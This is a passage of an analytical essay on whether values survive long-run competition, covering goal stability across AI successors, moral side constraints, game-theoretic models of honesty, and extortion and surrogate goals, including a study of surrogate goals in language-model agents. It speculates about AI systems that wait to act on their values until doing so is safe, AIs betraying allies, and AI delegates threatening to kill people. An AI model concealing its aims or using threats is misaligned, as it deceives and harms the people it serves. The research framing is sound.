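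The commenter worried that a civilisation that gave 96 percent of its storage to spare copies would be less fit to compete. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, would need this protection. Protecting those files would also take a smaller share of the civilisation's wealth as it grew. If the files stay the same size and wealth doubles every century, that share halves every century. Copying adds to c permanently only if the number of files that need protection grows as fast as wealth does.

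Indifferent owners would want few errors too. Finnveden suggested that random errors might rarely turn one coherent set of values into another, and might more often split an institution into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could conquer. Stable goals could also save money. A lender considering a 300-year loan would prefer a borrower whose successors will feel bound by the contract, and might charge careless families more. If the savings exceeded the cost of the checks, careful families would grow faster than careless ones.

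### Checking a cleverer successor

Majority votes among copies protect a file from accidental changes, but they don't show what a new kind of mind will do with it. If an AI stored its goals separately from its knowledge and planning methods, its owner could replace everything else and carry the goals over. Human values seem instead to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which experience can change. Finnveden and colleagues thought AI might be similar. They suggested restarting such a system to undo any drift, though the system would presumably also lose whatever it had learned since the last restart.

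Even a separate goal file might not be enough, because a successor has to interpret it. If an agent that builds orchestras leaves the instruction "maximise music", a successor that perceives the world very differently might apply the word "music" to different things.

Another commenter on *AGI and Lock-In* gave a harder case, in which a civilisation has fixed its goal as producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. A flaw in the AI's reasoning makes the argument convincing, but the new design actually produces something else. Most of the other AIs share the flaw, so a vote doesn't help. The civilisation could forbid all changes to the existing design, but that design may already be mistaken or very inefficient.

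Finnveden agreed with much of this. He thought a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AIs review it, and he guessed that competent civilisations that cared about being right would probably succeed. As an extreme alternative, which he called a bad idea, it could have most of its AIs do narrow jobs, let a few work on technology, and let none do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The commenter also doubted that anyone could separate technology from philosophy neatly, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

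The commenter's main complaint was that the expected loss from keeping goals fixed matters more than whether they can be kept fixed. If the only workable method lost 99 percent of the universe's potential value, few people would want it. This seems right, and the loss matters even more under competition, where a much smaller one could be fatal. *AGI and Lock-In* is mostly about feasibility, and its best case is a dominant institution with no serious rivals. Finnveden accepted that competition among several powers could prevent lasting stability in practice, though he thought they might also agree on a compromise, or each become stable behind strong defences.

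### Designs and colonies left untried

One disadvantage of passing goals on intact is that a careful owner has to turn down some opportunities. Suppose a new AI design arrives every ten years and makes its users 10 percent more productive. If she skips one design in ten because she can't verify it, and never makes up for the loss, she gives up about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. After a thousand years she has missed ten designs, and rivals who adopted them all are 2.6 times as productive as she is.

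An owner who adopts new designs late loses much less if she can eventually adopt them all. If she is always one year late, she stays about 1 percent behind, provided she can buy or copy what others have built. She can also let careless rivals go first and watch what happens to their values, so in effect they do some of her testing. Watching them is less useful if a new design behaves well for a century before its goals show.

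Colonies raise the same problem. The nearest stars beyond the sun are more than four light-years away, so a colony there would wait over eight years for a reply from home and would have to run itself. The home planet may reasonably fear that the colony will come to want something else. Many colonies in history have broken away. An owner with this fear may send fewer colonists than an indifferent owner, who sends as many as he can. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this problem because their probes carry short, fixed instructions, but a colony that has to invent new technology or fight clever opponents would need more freedom.

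So c is probably largest where a lot of new territory or technology is still unclaimed. Rivals can gain most there by acting fast, and careful owners have the least experience from which to predict what a successor will do. In a settled region with mature technology, nobody gains much from an untested design. History weakly supports the idea that strict control of values puts a society at a disadvantage, since the most powerful societies today aren't the ones that police their members' opinions most closely. But those societies can't copy or inspect minds, and strict governments may have failed for other reasons, such as bad economic policy.

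### Means that become ends

An orchestra lover who copies a Locust also has to work out what her plans for the year 2500 imply for this afternoon. The Locust skips this step because it already wants whatever helps it to grow. Similarly, a father who loves his daughter feeds her without calculating whether she will look after him in old age. An agent can compete well because it happens to want things that help it compete, or because it reasons well about how to pursue other goals. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, but an agent weak in both will lose.

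This means it could matter how early in the competition good planners appear. If early AI systems are about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people, one that cares about humans will tend to act on that concern immediately, even when doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Selection would then weaken the concern. A later system that planned well could have the same concern but wait to act on it until doing so was safe. The fewer generations of competition before such planners appear, the more of the original concern might survive.

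Once an agent has distant goals, planning from them should take very little effort. Almost every distant goal implies gathering resources first, so the orchestra lover can work this out once and then save out of habit. People rely on thousands of habits like this and drop them when circumstances change. When her habit stops working, she has to think again, but the Locust probably has to find a new way to expand then too.

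The habit itself may be a bigger danger. An organisation that saves for 500 years will hire people who are good at saving and promote those who enjoy it. Their successors may come to regard spending money on an orchestra as a failure. By copying the Locust for so long, the founder has increased m, and her organisation has moved towards the growth-loving values that Carlsmith fears. Competition doesn't remove managers who have stopped caring about music, because they save just as well as the others. Unused abilities can decay in the same way. Fish in dark caves often become blind over many generations, partly because blindness no longer harms them.

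She could appoint trustees whose only job is to remember what the money is for. But they would need enough power to overrule the managers, who would control the money.

### Would the new values be worth having?

One response is to accept that descendants will want different things. Our ancestors' values changed as their world changed, and this is partly why living creatures so often want things they can get. Few people insist that people in a thousand years must like today's songs. If they communicate mostly in writing and lose some of their interest in sound, music may become a minority taste while other arts flourish. An orchestra lover would regret this, but she might still prefer it to a single ruler who could keep everyone's values fixed, because such a ruler could make terrible mistakes and no competitor would be left to correct them.

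How comforting this is depends on how far the changes go. We judge past changes by the values they gave us, so naturally we mostly approve of the result. Someone can also accept a future without much music and still reject one without happiness.

Competition produced creatures that like their friends, play games and get angry at cheats. These traits helped our ancestors cooperate and learn. Cooperation tends to benefit agents that have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, and gain more from trade than from theft. Minds that can't calculate the consequences of every theft also benefit from following a simple rule against stealing and teaching it to their children.

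AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they could remember every past dealing and communicate much faster. But one system might become strong enough to ignore the rest, or rivals might merge instead of trading. AI systems would also have little need for trust if they could read each other's plans, and little need for rules if they could easily work out the best moment to betray an ally.

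Cooperating is also different from caring. A machine that helps its neighbour only because it expects a favour in return will stop when the favours stop, while a friend would keep helping. A planner good enough to cooperate whenever that benefits it doesn't need to like anyone. The skill that lets kind values survive, by waiting to act on them, therefore also removes one of the reasons competition produced kindness. Cooperation among machines also wouldn't have to include humans, just as people cooperate with each other on an enormous scale and still keep billions of animals in factory farms.

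The starting point may matter even if values never become completely fixed. After hundreds of millions of years of harsh competition, humans still have backbones inherited from ancient fish. If several ways of life can survive equally well, those that exist early have a better chance of lasting than those nobody has tried. If requiring successors to keep orchestras would put them at too great a competitive disadvantage, founders might therefore do better to create successors who enjoy beautiful things and care about each other, and let them decide what to build.

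## Side constraints and moral scruples

A successor that faithfully keeps its founder's goals also keeps her scruples. If a founder loved orchestras but would never have cheated a lender to pay for one, her successor will pass up profitable frauds for as long as it exists, while a statue builder's less scrupulous successor commits them. Checking the successors more carefully doesn't remove this disadvantage, because hers is doing exactly what she wanted.

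### Three people who won't cheat

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called rules like hers side constraints. A side constraint forbids certain acts whatever their benefits. Nozick contrasted it with the goal of having as few wrongs in the world as possible. Someone with that goal would commit one murder to prevent two others. Someone under a side constraint against murder would not, because the rule is about what she does and not about the total. (Nozick left open whether a person may break such a rule to avert a catastrophe.)

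Two other people might refuse the same fraud for different reasons. One dislikes the harm it does to the lender and weighs that harm against the music, so she will refuse if the gain is small and accept if it is big enough. A galaxy full of happy people would outweigh almost any harm along the way, so with that prize at stake she may behave much like the statue builder. But she may refuse at any scale if the harm grows with the gains. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. If every factory needs miserable workers, for example, doubling the number of factories also doubles the misery.

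The other is honest because she expects that if she cheated, she would get caught and lose her credit. She gives up nothing by being honest, since honesty is her best strategy, and a Locust that judged the odds equally well would be honest too.

Answering a question after his talk, Carlsmith said it was no surprise that the strategy-stealing assumption came from a broadly consequentialist tradition, one that judges acts by their results. People in that tradition picture a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser, both willing to do whatever works. The assumption is much less obviously true for someone with side constraints.

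### What a rule costs

Let A be everything an owner could do, C the part of A that her rules permit, and g(a) the growth that an action a produces. Then

max g(a) over C ≤ max g(a) over A

because every option in C is also in A. If the best option happens to be a permitted one, the two sides are equal and the rule costs nothing. But a rule can never raise the best growth available to her, as long as other people respond only to what she does and not to the fact that she has the rule.

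This claim is about the best she could do. Someone who judges risk badly might grow richer under a rule against fraud, because without the rule he would try frauds that fail.

Suppose the unscrupulous owner's wealth grows at 5 percent a year and the scrupulous owner's at 4.8 percent, so her rules cost her one twenty-fifth of her returns. Her wealth relative to his falls by half in

ln 2 / 0.002 ≈ 350 years

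If they started equal, she then owns a third of their combined wealth, and after a thousand years she owns 12 percent. She could make up the difference by saving more. By the formula for private saving, a discount rate 0.2 percentage points below his would be enough, but she would still fall behind someone who is as patient as she is and has no scruples.

Paying for present consumption out of a separate fund, as Christiano suggested, works reasonably well for parties and comfortable houses but badly for preferences about means. Someone who refuses to commit fraud can't confine that rule to a separate fund, because it covers every deal the long-run fund makes, and the resulting loss recurs each year. She could hire a manager without scruples and ask no questions, but most people who object to fraud also object to paying someone else to commit it.

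In Carlsmith's version of the problem, a paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when good agents aren't. He observes that in fiction the good side tends to win anyway. He also concedes that a bad value system could have side constraints of its own, in which case there would be no asymmetry.

If lovers of orchestras and lovers of statues are equally scrupulous, fraud enriches the cheats in both camps, so orchestras keep their share of resources but honesty declines. Anyone who values honesty for its own sake will count that decline as a loss, and it is selection on a final value, but it doesn't threaten the other things honest people care about.

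### When other people can see the scruples

The inequality holds other people's reactions fixed, and in life they react. Lenders charge known cheats more, or don't lend to them at all.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a comparison between two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits it most at each moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them, and refuses to cooperate with the rest. Straightforward maximisers would do better if nobody could tell the two apart, but if everyone could, constrained maximisers would cooperate only with each other. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their character better than chance but not with certainty.

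How much better than chance they need to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose two agents get 2/3 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if neither does, while a successful cheat gets 1 and the victim gets nothing. Let r be the fraction of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one. The expected payoffs are

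constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

so constraint pays when

p/q > 1 + 1/r

| Constrained maximisers in the population | How many times p must exceed q |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

Whether scruples are an advantage can depend on how common they are in a society. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, constraint helps the agents who practise it once they make up about 29 percent of the population. Below that share, scrupulous agents do worse than others, and the rarer they become, the harder it is to meet the condition under which constraint helps them.

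The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make character visible. A person who would feel terrible after cheating is a safe partner even when nobody could catch her, and signs of such feelings, such as blushing, are hard to fake. In his model, people can pay to examine a possible partner. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, two cheats earn 2 each, a cheat with an honest partner earns 6 and leaves the partner with nothing, and a reliable examination costs 1. If fewer than three-quarters of people are honest, honest people do better by examining everyone. They then earn 3, while the cheats, who can only partner with each other, earn 2. If more than three-quarters are honest, examination isn't worth the cost, and cheats earn more than honest people. The population settles at three-quarters honest. If examination cost more than 2, cheats would earn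 more whatever the mix.

So scruples can survive competition in these models, but only if honest agents are common enough or detection is good enough. A winning strategy that needs no partners, such as seizing unclaimed stars, gives them no such help. (Carlsmith is also wary of reading much into the success of liberal societies, since about a hundred years of data is little evidence about all possible political strategies.)

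### Can a Locust buy a conscience?

An unscrupulous agent that sees honest people getting the best partners has a reason to bind itself to honesty. It could leave a deposit with a third party or, if it is a machine, let its partners read its code. Gauthier's constrained maximiser is similar, since it starts out self-interested and adopts its disposition because doing so benefits it. If a Locust can bind itself easily and visibly, it can steal the strategy of being honest, and an honest owner's conscience gives her no advantage over it.

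Binding commitments can be expensive, though. If a Locust had to keep 4 percent of its wealth in a deposit that earned nothing, while the rest earned 5 percent, it would lose 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, the same amount the orchestra lover loses to her scruples. A contract also covers only the cases its drafters foresaw, whereas a partner who trusts an owner's conscience can leave the unforeseen cases to her.

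However, the Locust can make binding commitments to strong and useful partners and still cheat the weak. A general scruple against harming people protects the weak too, but partners won't offer better terms for that protection unless they care about it. Promise-keeping is therefore likely to survive competition much better than scruples about harming the powerless.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

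Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes how competition might lead people to act less ethically even if they still value ethical conduct. He assumes that owners of firms value such conduct but will pay less for it when they are poorer. If one firm hires children and cuts its prices, its competitors' incomes fall, and so does the amount they will pay to keep children out of their own factories. Competitors that still refuse to hire children may go out of business. He gives similar accounts of corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings and universities' commercial activities.

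Only some of this is selection. An owner who hires children because his profits have collapsed may have the same values as before, and might stop if he got rich again. The sale of government posts is a clearer case of selection. When senior officials auction jobs that bring in bribes, honest candidates can't afford the jobs, so dishonest ones get the power.

Shleifer also shows that misconduct doesn't always give a firm an advantage. A bribe that reduces a firm's taxes lowers its costs, and neither the firm nor the official has a reason to report it, so competition among firms spreads the practice. A bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to raises its costs and gives it a reason to complain.

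Shleifer doubts that markets alone will punish misconduct, or that regulation will achieve much where enforcement is weak. He is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people pay more for ethical behaviour and come to hold more inclusive moral views. This is a good reason to expect better conduct on average, but a weaker reason to expect a scrupulous owner to keep her share of wealth. If she gets ten times richer and spends more on her scruples while a rival doesn't, she falls behind the rival faster. He argues from examples and doesn't measure how much growth ethical firms give up.

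*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023), a theoretical paper, finds that intense competition doesn't crowd out consequentialist ethics but may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. A supplier that treated its standards as side constraints would not lower them, so it would have to shrink or close instead.

Experiments have tested whether competition changes what people are willing to do. In the best known, *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered students money for letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus and would otherwise have been killed. When students decided alone, 46 percent took 10 euros. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, 72 percent of sellers accepted 10 euros or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent were willing to trade, and the average price of a mouse's life fell to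 5.10 euros, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013).

Falk's explanation, in the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that traders tell themselves someone else will do the deal if they don't. That gives some justification to a person who cares only about how many mice die, but it doesn't justify violating a side constraint, which concerns what she does herself.

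Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that shoppers normally take or leave a fixed price, so the students who decided alone were the ones in a typical market. They also noted that about the same proportion of mice died either way, 45.9 percent when students decided alone and 47.7 percent when two of them bargained. The bargainers also played ten rounds, while the others chose once.

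Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested that last difference. Their subjects could take up to 20 Swiss francs, or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some bargained and some decided alone, and in each case some did it once and others ten times. These are the percentages who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

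| | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Bargaining made no significant difference, but repetition did. Among those who decided alone ten times, about 40 percent named the same price in every round, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. Among the rest, whose prices varied, nearly 90 percent accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 42 percent did so every time. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have felt that behaving well in one round entitled them to behave worse in another.

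In competition over centuries, repetition may matter more than bargaining, because owners are tempted to break their rules every year. Growth depends on how often an owner gives in, so the median gain that would get her to break her rule is probably a better guide than the lowest. An owner who breaks her rule one year in ten has a weak side constraint, but it also slows her growth less.

A much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), suggests that no single experiment can settle whether competition affects moral behaviour. The researchers had 45 teams each design an online experiment on the question, then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments. In one, people could exaggerate how many puzzles they had solved, and some got a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed for a 10-pound prize and then decided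 how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

Competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations on average, an effect so small that someone who competed would behave worse than someone who hadn't only about 52 percent of the time. The true effect also varied between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, which implies that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The most relevant designs here are the 26 in which behaving badly could help a participant win. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these and the others, though they had limited power to detect one.

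All these experiments measure how the same sort of people behave under different conditions. None measures selection, because cheaters can't reinvest their winnings and come back richer. The experiments also last minutes or hours, mostly among strangers who can't build a reputation, which removes the advantage that Gauthier and Frank describe.

### The price of avoiding tobacco

Stock markets come closer, because some investors refuse certain shares for decades, with real money. *The Price of Sin* (2009), by the economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, studied American companies that sold alcohol, tobacco or gambling. Pension funds and other institutions sensitive to public opinion held fewer of these companies' shares. Between 1965 and 2006, the shares returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable ones. They argue that when many investors shun a company, its share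 price falls, so those who do buy earn a higher return.

David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi disputed this in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), arguing that the extra return disappears after adjusting for how profitable the companies are and how cautiously they invest. If so, a scrupulous investor could get the same return by buying profitable, cautious companies in other industries.

Even if the premium is real, it might cost her little. If the shunned shares make up 2 percent of the market and return 3 percentage points more a year, leaving them out lowers her annual growth by 0.06 points, and her wealth relative to an ordinary investor's would take more than a thousand years to halve. A rival who put half his money into them would gain 1.5 points a year on her and double his wealth relative to hers in about 46 years, but he would be betting heavily on a few industries.

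A premium of this kind also shrinks as the investors who refuse the shares lose relative wealth, since their refusal is what creates it. Suppose scrupulous and unscrupulous investors start with equal wealth, the unscrupulous initially earn 0.2 percentage points a year more, and this gap falls in proportion to the scrupulous investors' share of total wealth. After a thousand years, the scrupulous investors own 21 percent of the wealth, compared with 12 percent if the gap had stayed constant. After 10,000 years, they own 2.6 percent, compared with about two parts in a billion.

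Other scruples don't have this protection. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves the same amount however many competitors do it, so the cost of refusing doesn't fall as the refusers grow poorer. For protection, owners who refuse would need customers who pay more for clean production, or a majority willing to ban the dumping.

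## Extortion and bargaining power

A business owner who refuses to dump waste in a river slowly falls behind rivals who save money by dumping theirs. A rival who knows she loves the river could gain more by threatening to poison it unless she pays him. Peaceful trade would leave both of them better off than if they had never met, but his threat leaves her worse off whether or not she pays. She can't steal his strategy unless he also loves something that she is able and willing to destroy.

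Christiano described a much larger threat, in which 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless the other 99 percent agree to split it evenly. If the majority gives in, the extorters' share rises from 1 percent to 50 percent. The majority could make the same threat to get the last 1 percent, but it would be risking 99 percent of the world to gain 1 percent. If its values are linear in resources and it always carries out its threats, its threat is worth making only if the minority is more than 99 percent likely to give in. The minority risks 1 percent to gain 49 percent, so its threat is worth making if the majority is more than 2 percent likely to give in.

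Dividing the majority into 99 groups, as in Taylor's proof, doesn't help. If each of the 100 groups demanded half the world, their demands would add up to 50 times what exists. Her theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed total, and these agents can reduce the total to zero.

### Three bargains

John Nash proposed a rule for how two sides might divide something. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails, and picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point. Nash derived the rule from conditions he thought a reasonable agreement should meet, such as wasting nothing. Real negotiators may not follow it, but it shows how much an agreement depends on what each side would get without one.

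Suppose orchestra lovers own 99 percent of the world, statue builders own 1 percent, and each side's utility equals its share. Let a be what the orchestra lovers get if bargaining fails, and b what the statue builders get. If an agreement gives the orchestra lovers x, the product is

(x − a) × (1 − x − b)

The two factors always add up to 1 − a − b, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Therefore

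x = (1 + a − b) / 2

| If bargaining fails | a | b | Orchestra lovers get | Statue builders get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each side keeps its own holding | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| Both sides end up with nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| The orchestra lovers suffer something worse than having nothing | −1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

If each side keeps its own holdings when bargaining fails, bargaining doesn't require credible threats, only that each side can defend what it owns.

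The orchestra lovers will agree to an even split only if they believe the statue builders would otherwise destroy everything, including their own 1 percent. Once the orchestra lovers have refused, the statue builders have no reason to carry out the threat, so they must commit themselves beforehand, for instance by building a machine that acts without them. This bargain penalises whichever side has more to lose, whatever its values, so the orchestra lovers could make the same threat if they owned the 1 percent.

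The bottom row does depend on values. A utility of −1 means that failure is as bad for the orchestra lovers as owning the whole world would be good. The worst outcome for someone who wants only statues is having none, but someone who also hates suffering can do much worse than owning nothing. To get everything, the statue builders must be able to cause an outcome this bad. They must also convince the orchestra lovers that they would sacrifice their own holding to do it, and that giving in would end the extortion, since nobody has much reason to give in to an extorter who will come back with another demand.

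### The price of a threat

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob only wants to keep as much money as possible this time, he should pay when he thinks the chance that she would press it if he refused is above 10 percent.

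By Nash's rule, she could ask for more. If carrying out a threat would cost the victim h and the extorter c, it lowers a by h and b by c, so the extorter gains

(h − c) / 2

For Alice this comes to $4,750. A threat therefore improves the extorter's bargain only if it would hurt the victim more than the extorter. If Bob had the same button, the two threats would cancel out, and Alice and Bob would each keep $10,000. Extortion changes the mix of values only when some values make their holders easier to hurt or more willing to hurt others.

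### Caution at the bargaining table

Under Nash's rule, a bargainer also usually does worse the more risk-averse he is, as Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981. Suppose that failure leaves both sides with nothing, and that the orchestra lovers' utility is the square root of their share, because a few fine orchestras would give them most of what they want. The statue builders value every unit equally. If x is the orchestra lovers' share, the product of the two utilities is √x × (1 − x), which is largest when x is 1/3, so the orchestra lovers get a third of the world instead of half. If failure would instead leave each side with its own holding, the orchestra lovers would still keep their 99 percent, because there would be nothing to bargain over.

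Under Nash's rule, attitudes to risk affect how two sides divide the world, even when they can do so without gambling. The usual explanation is that talks might break down, and whoever fears this more will settle for less. That explanation comes from outside the model, because Nash's rule doesn't include any chance of a breakdown.

The rule that risk aversion weakens a bargainer has exceptions. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave someone worse off than no agreement. A more cautious person then needs better terms before she will sign. If orchestra lovers owned ships that were essential to a dangerous expedition, their caution could let them demand a larger share of whatever it found. Martin Osborne studied a simple bargaining model related to wars of attrition, in which each side waits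 for the other to give way. In his model, one player's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent, and a player may want to seem more risk-averse than he is. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between caution and weak bargaining "highly fragile".

So bargaining probably gives some advantage to people whose wants are hard to satisfy, as saving does when returns are high. But the advantage depends on the kind of bargain, and it exists only when there is something to divide.

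### Bodies, minds and suffering

Anyone who wants particular living people to survive has to protect fragile bodies. A virus that killed every human might not harm an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and the AI could keep copies of itself on many asteroids. People can protect their plans for the distant future by instructing their AI delegates to carry on after they die, but as long as they want to live, others can still extort them by threatening to kill them.

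Their delegates inherit this weakness. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what people want. Another AI seeking those resources might threaten to kill people, because that would be the most effective way to violate their preferences.

A clever extorter could also manipulate people, for example by convincing a frightened owner that a bluff is real. The owner could let her delegate do all the negotiating and never read the messages, so there would be little point in trying to frighten her. But the delegate would then have to decide how much of her wealth to give up for her safety, and she might not want to leave that decision to anyone else.

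Concern about suffering may be the hardest value to protect from extortion. A statue builder can guard his statues, but if someone cares about suffering wherever it happens, an extorter can threaten to create it behind his own defences. Defence dominance makes this worse because the extorter can't easily be stopped.

How much extorters can demand depends on how much misery they can produce per unit of resources. Suppose they own 1 percent of the world and threaten to spend all of it on creating miserable creatures. If the misery a unit of resources produces is as bad as the happiness it could have produced is good, the threat gains them nothing. If the misery is 10 times as bad, they end up with 5.5 percent of the world, and if it is 100 times as bad, they get about half.

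### Could a small group destroy everything?

On a single planet, a small group with an engineered disease might come close to destroying everything its victims care about. A civilisation spread over many galaxies would be much harder to destroy, for the same reasons that space warfare favours defenders. Vacuum decay is a possible exception.

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If some region fell into a lower one, it would form a bubble that grew at nearly the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our vacuum could decay in this way, provided that current physics still holds at energies far beyond any experiment. Even then, the expected wait for it to happen naturally would be vastly longer than the age of the universe. Nobody knows whether someone could trigger it on purpose. Cosmic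 ray collisions have not triggered it, even at higher energies than any particle accelerator can reach, but this is weak evidence that a device built for the purpose would fail.

Such a device still wouldn't destroy everything, because the bubble could never reach galaxies that recede fast enough. People already settled there would be safe.

An extorter also couldn't demonstrate the device without using it, so the victims would have to guess whether it worked. Orchestra lovers with linear values who own 99 percent of the world should give up 49 percentage points only if they think refusing is at least 49 percent likely to end everything. If they put the chance at 1 percent, they should give up no more than 1 percent of what they own. An extorter gains nothing unless other people take the danger seriously, whereas reckless groups accept a danger for some other benefit.

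### Refusing to pay

Bob could commit himself never to pay. If Alice knows this before she threatens him, she has no reason to make the threat, because pressing the button would lose her $500 and gain her nothing. The disagreement point is then what each of them owns. But if she has already set the button to trigger automatically when no payment arrives, he will lose everything by keeping his commitment.

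Baumann worries that extorters might punish people who commit to refusing, to discourage others from making the same commitment. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection and thinks such commitments might still be valuable.

Two sides can also commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may commit before they discover the conflict. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but that would give its rival a reason to demand more. Each AI may also consider its own 60 percent fair and the other's demand extortion, so a rule against giving in to extortion wouldn't settle the dispute.

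Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict includes the game of Chicken among its standard examples of dilemmas. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The game has two stable outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers a different one. If both hold out for their preferred outcome, they crash.

### Giving extorters a harmless target

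Baumann's proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that nobody cared about before, so that extorters will threaten that instead. His example is an agent that strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter who would have threatened to kill her can threaten to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, nothing that she originally cared about has suffered. (According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016.)

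Extorters will threaten to make platinum spheres instead of threatening her life only if they believe that she cares about the spheres as much as about her life. The new threat should also have about the same downsides for them as the old one. If making spheres is legal and murder isn't, the surrogate goal makes extortion less risky and she may face more of it. If platinum becomes scarce, extorters may go back to threatening her life. She can't easily get the balance right. Baumann (2019) points out in *Surrogate goals and private information* that an extorter may know things she doesn't about the downsides of each threat for him, such as lost reputation.

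Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking someone's business, and a threat to burn the same amount. They wanted the models to give in to both threats equally often.

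Simply explaining the idea to a model worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first detected the threat to burn money, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation in a separate conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals, so that knowing the threat was harmless couldn't influence its decision. Training models directly on the desired responses worked about as well but had more side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, direct training changed the models' behaviour by about 9 percent, compared with at most 1 to 5 percent for the three-step method. The models were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues expect surrogate goals to be harder to design when a victim can fight back in other ways or a threat affects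 third parties.

A surrogate goal doesn't protect its owner's share of resources. It works by leaving her just as likely to pay as before, so an extorter can still take half her wealth by threatening to make the sphere she has adopted the goal of preventing. If values that are easy to threaten lose resources without surrogate goals, they will lose about as much with them. The benefit is that if negotiation fails, the extorter makes a sphere instead of causing a disaster.

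### Agreements that don't depend on who would have won

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) studied negotiations that people leave to delegates. They asked whether changing the delegates' instructions could make everyone better off, no matter how the delegates would have behaved under the original instructions. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, and a surrogate goal is one example.

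Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a version of Chicken. One of the drivers has an extra option, conceding, which gives the other driver 8 and herself 0. She would never choose it on her own, because swerving is always better for her. But the two drivers together get more from it than from any other outcome, so it becomes useful if they can pay each other. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper instead of driving, and to turn the result into actions and payments that change every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

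| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with slips of paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, one swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Halving all the payoffs and adding the same amount to each doesn't change which choices are worth making, so each driver has the same reasons to dare as before. The agreement makes no outcome worse for either driver, and they don't have to agree about who would have won. Crashes can still happen under the agreement. When both write "dare", they can reach −2 each by using a random device that gives a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and otherwise has both swerve.

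The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the idea to two agents negotiating over the values of a future AI. One demands half of the influence over those values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could both keep these demands but agree to fight for control without the device if talks fail. They could even agree to accept the result of a simulated war.

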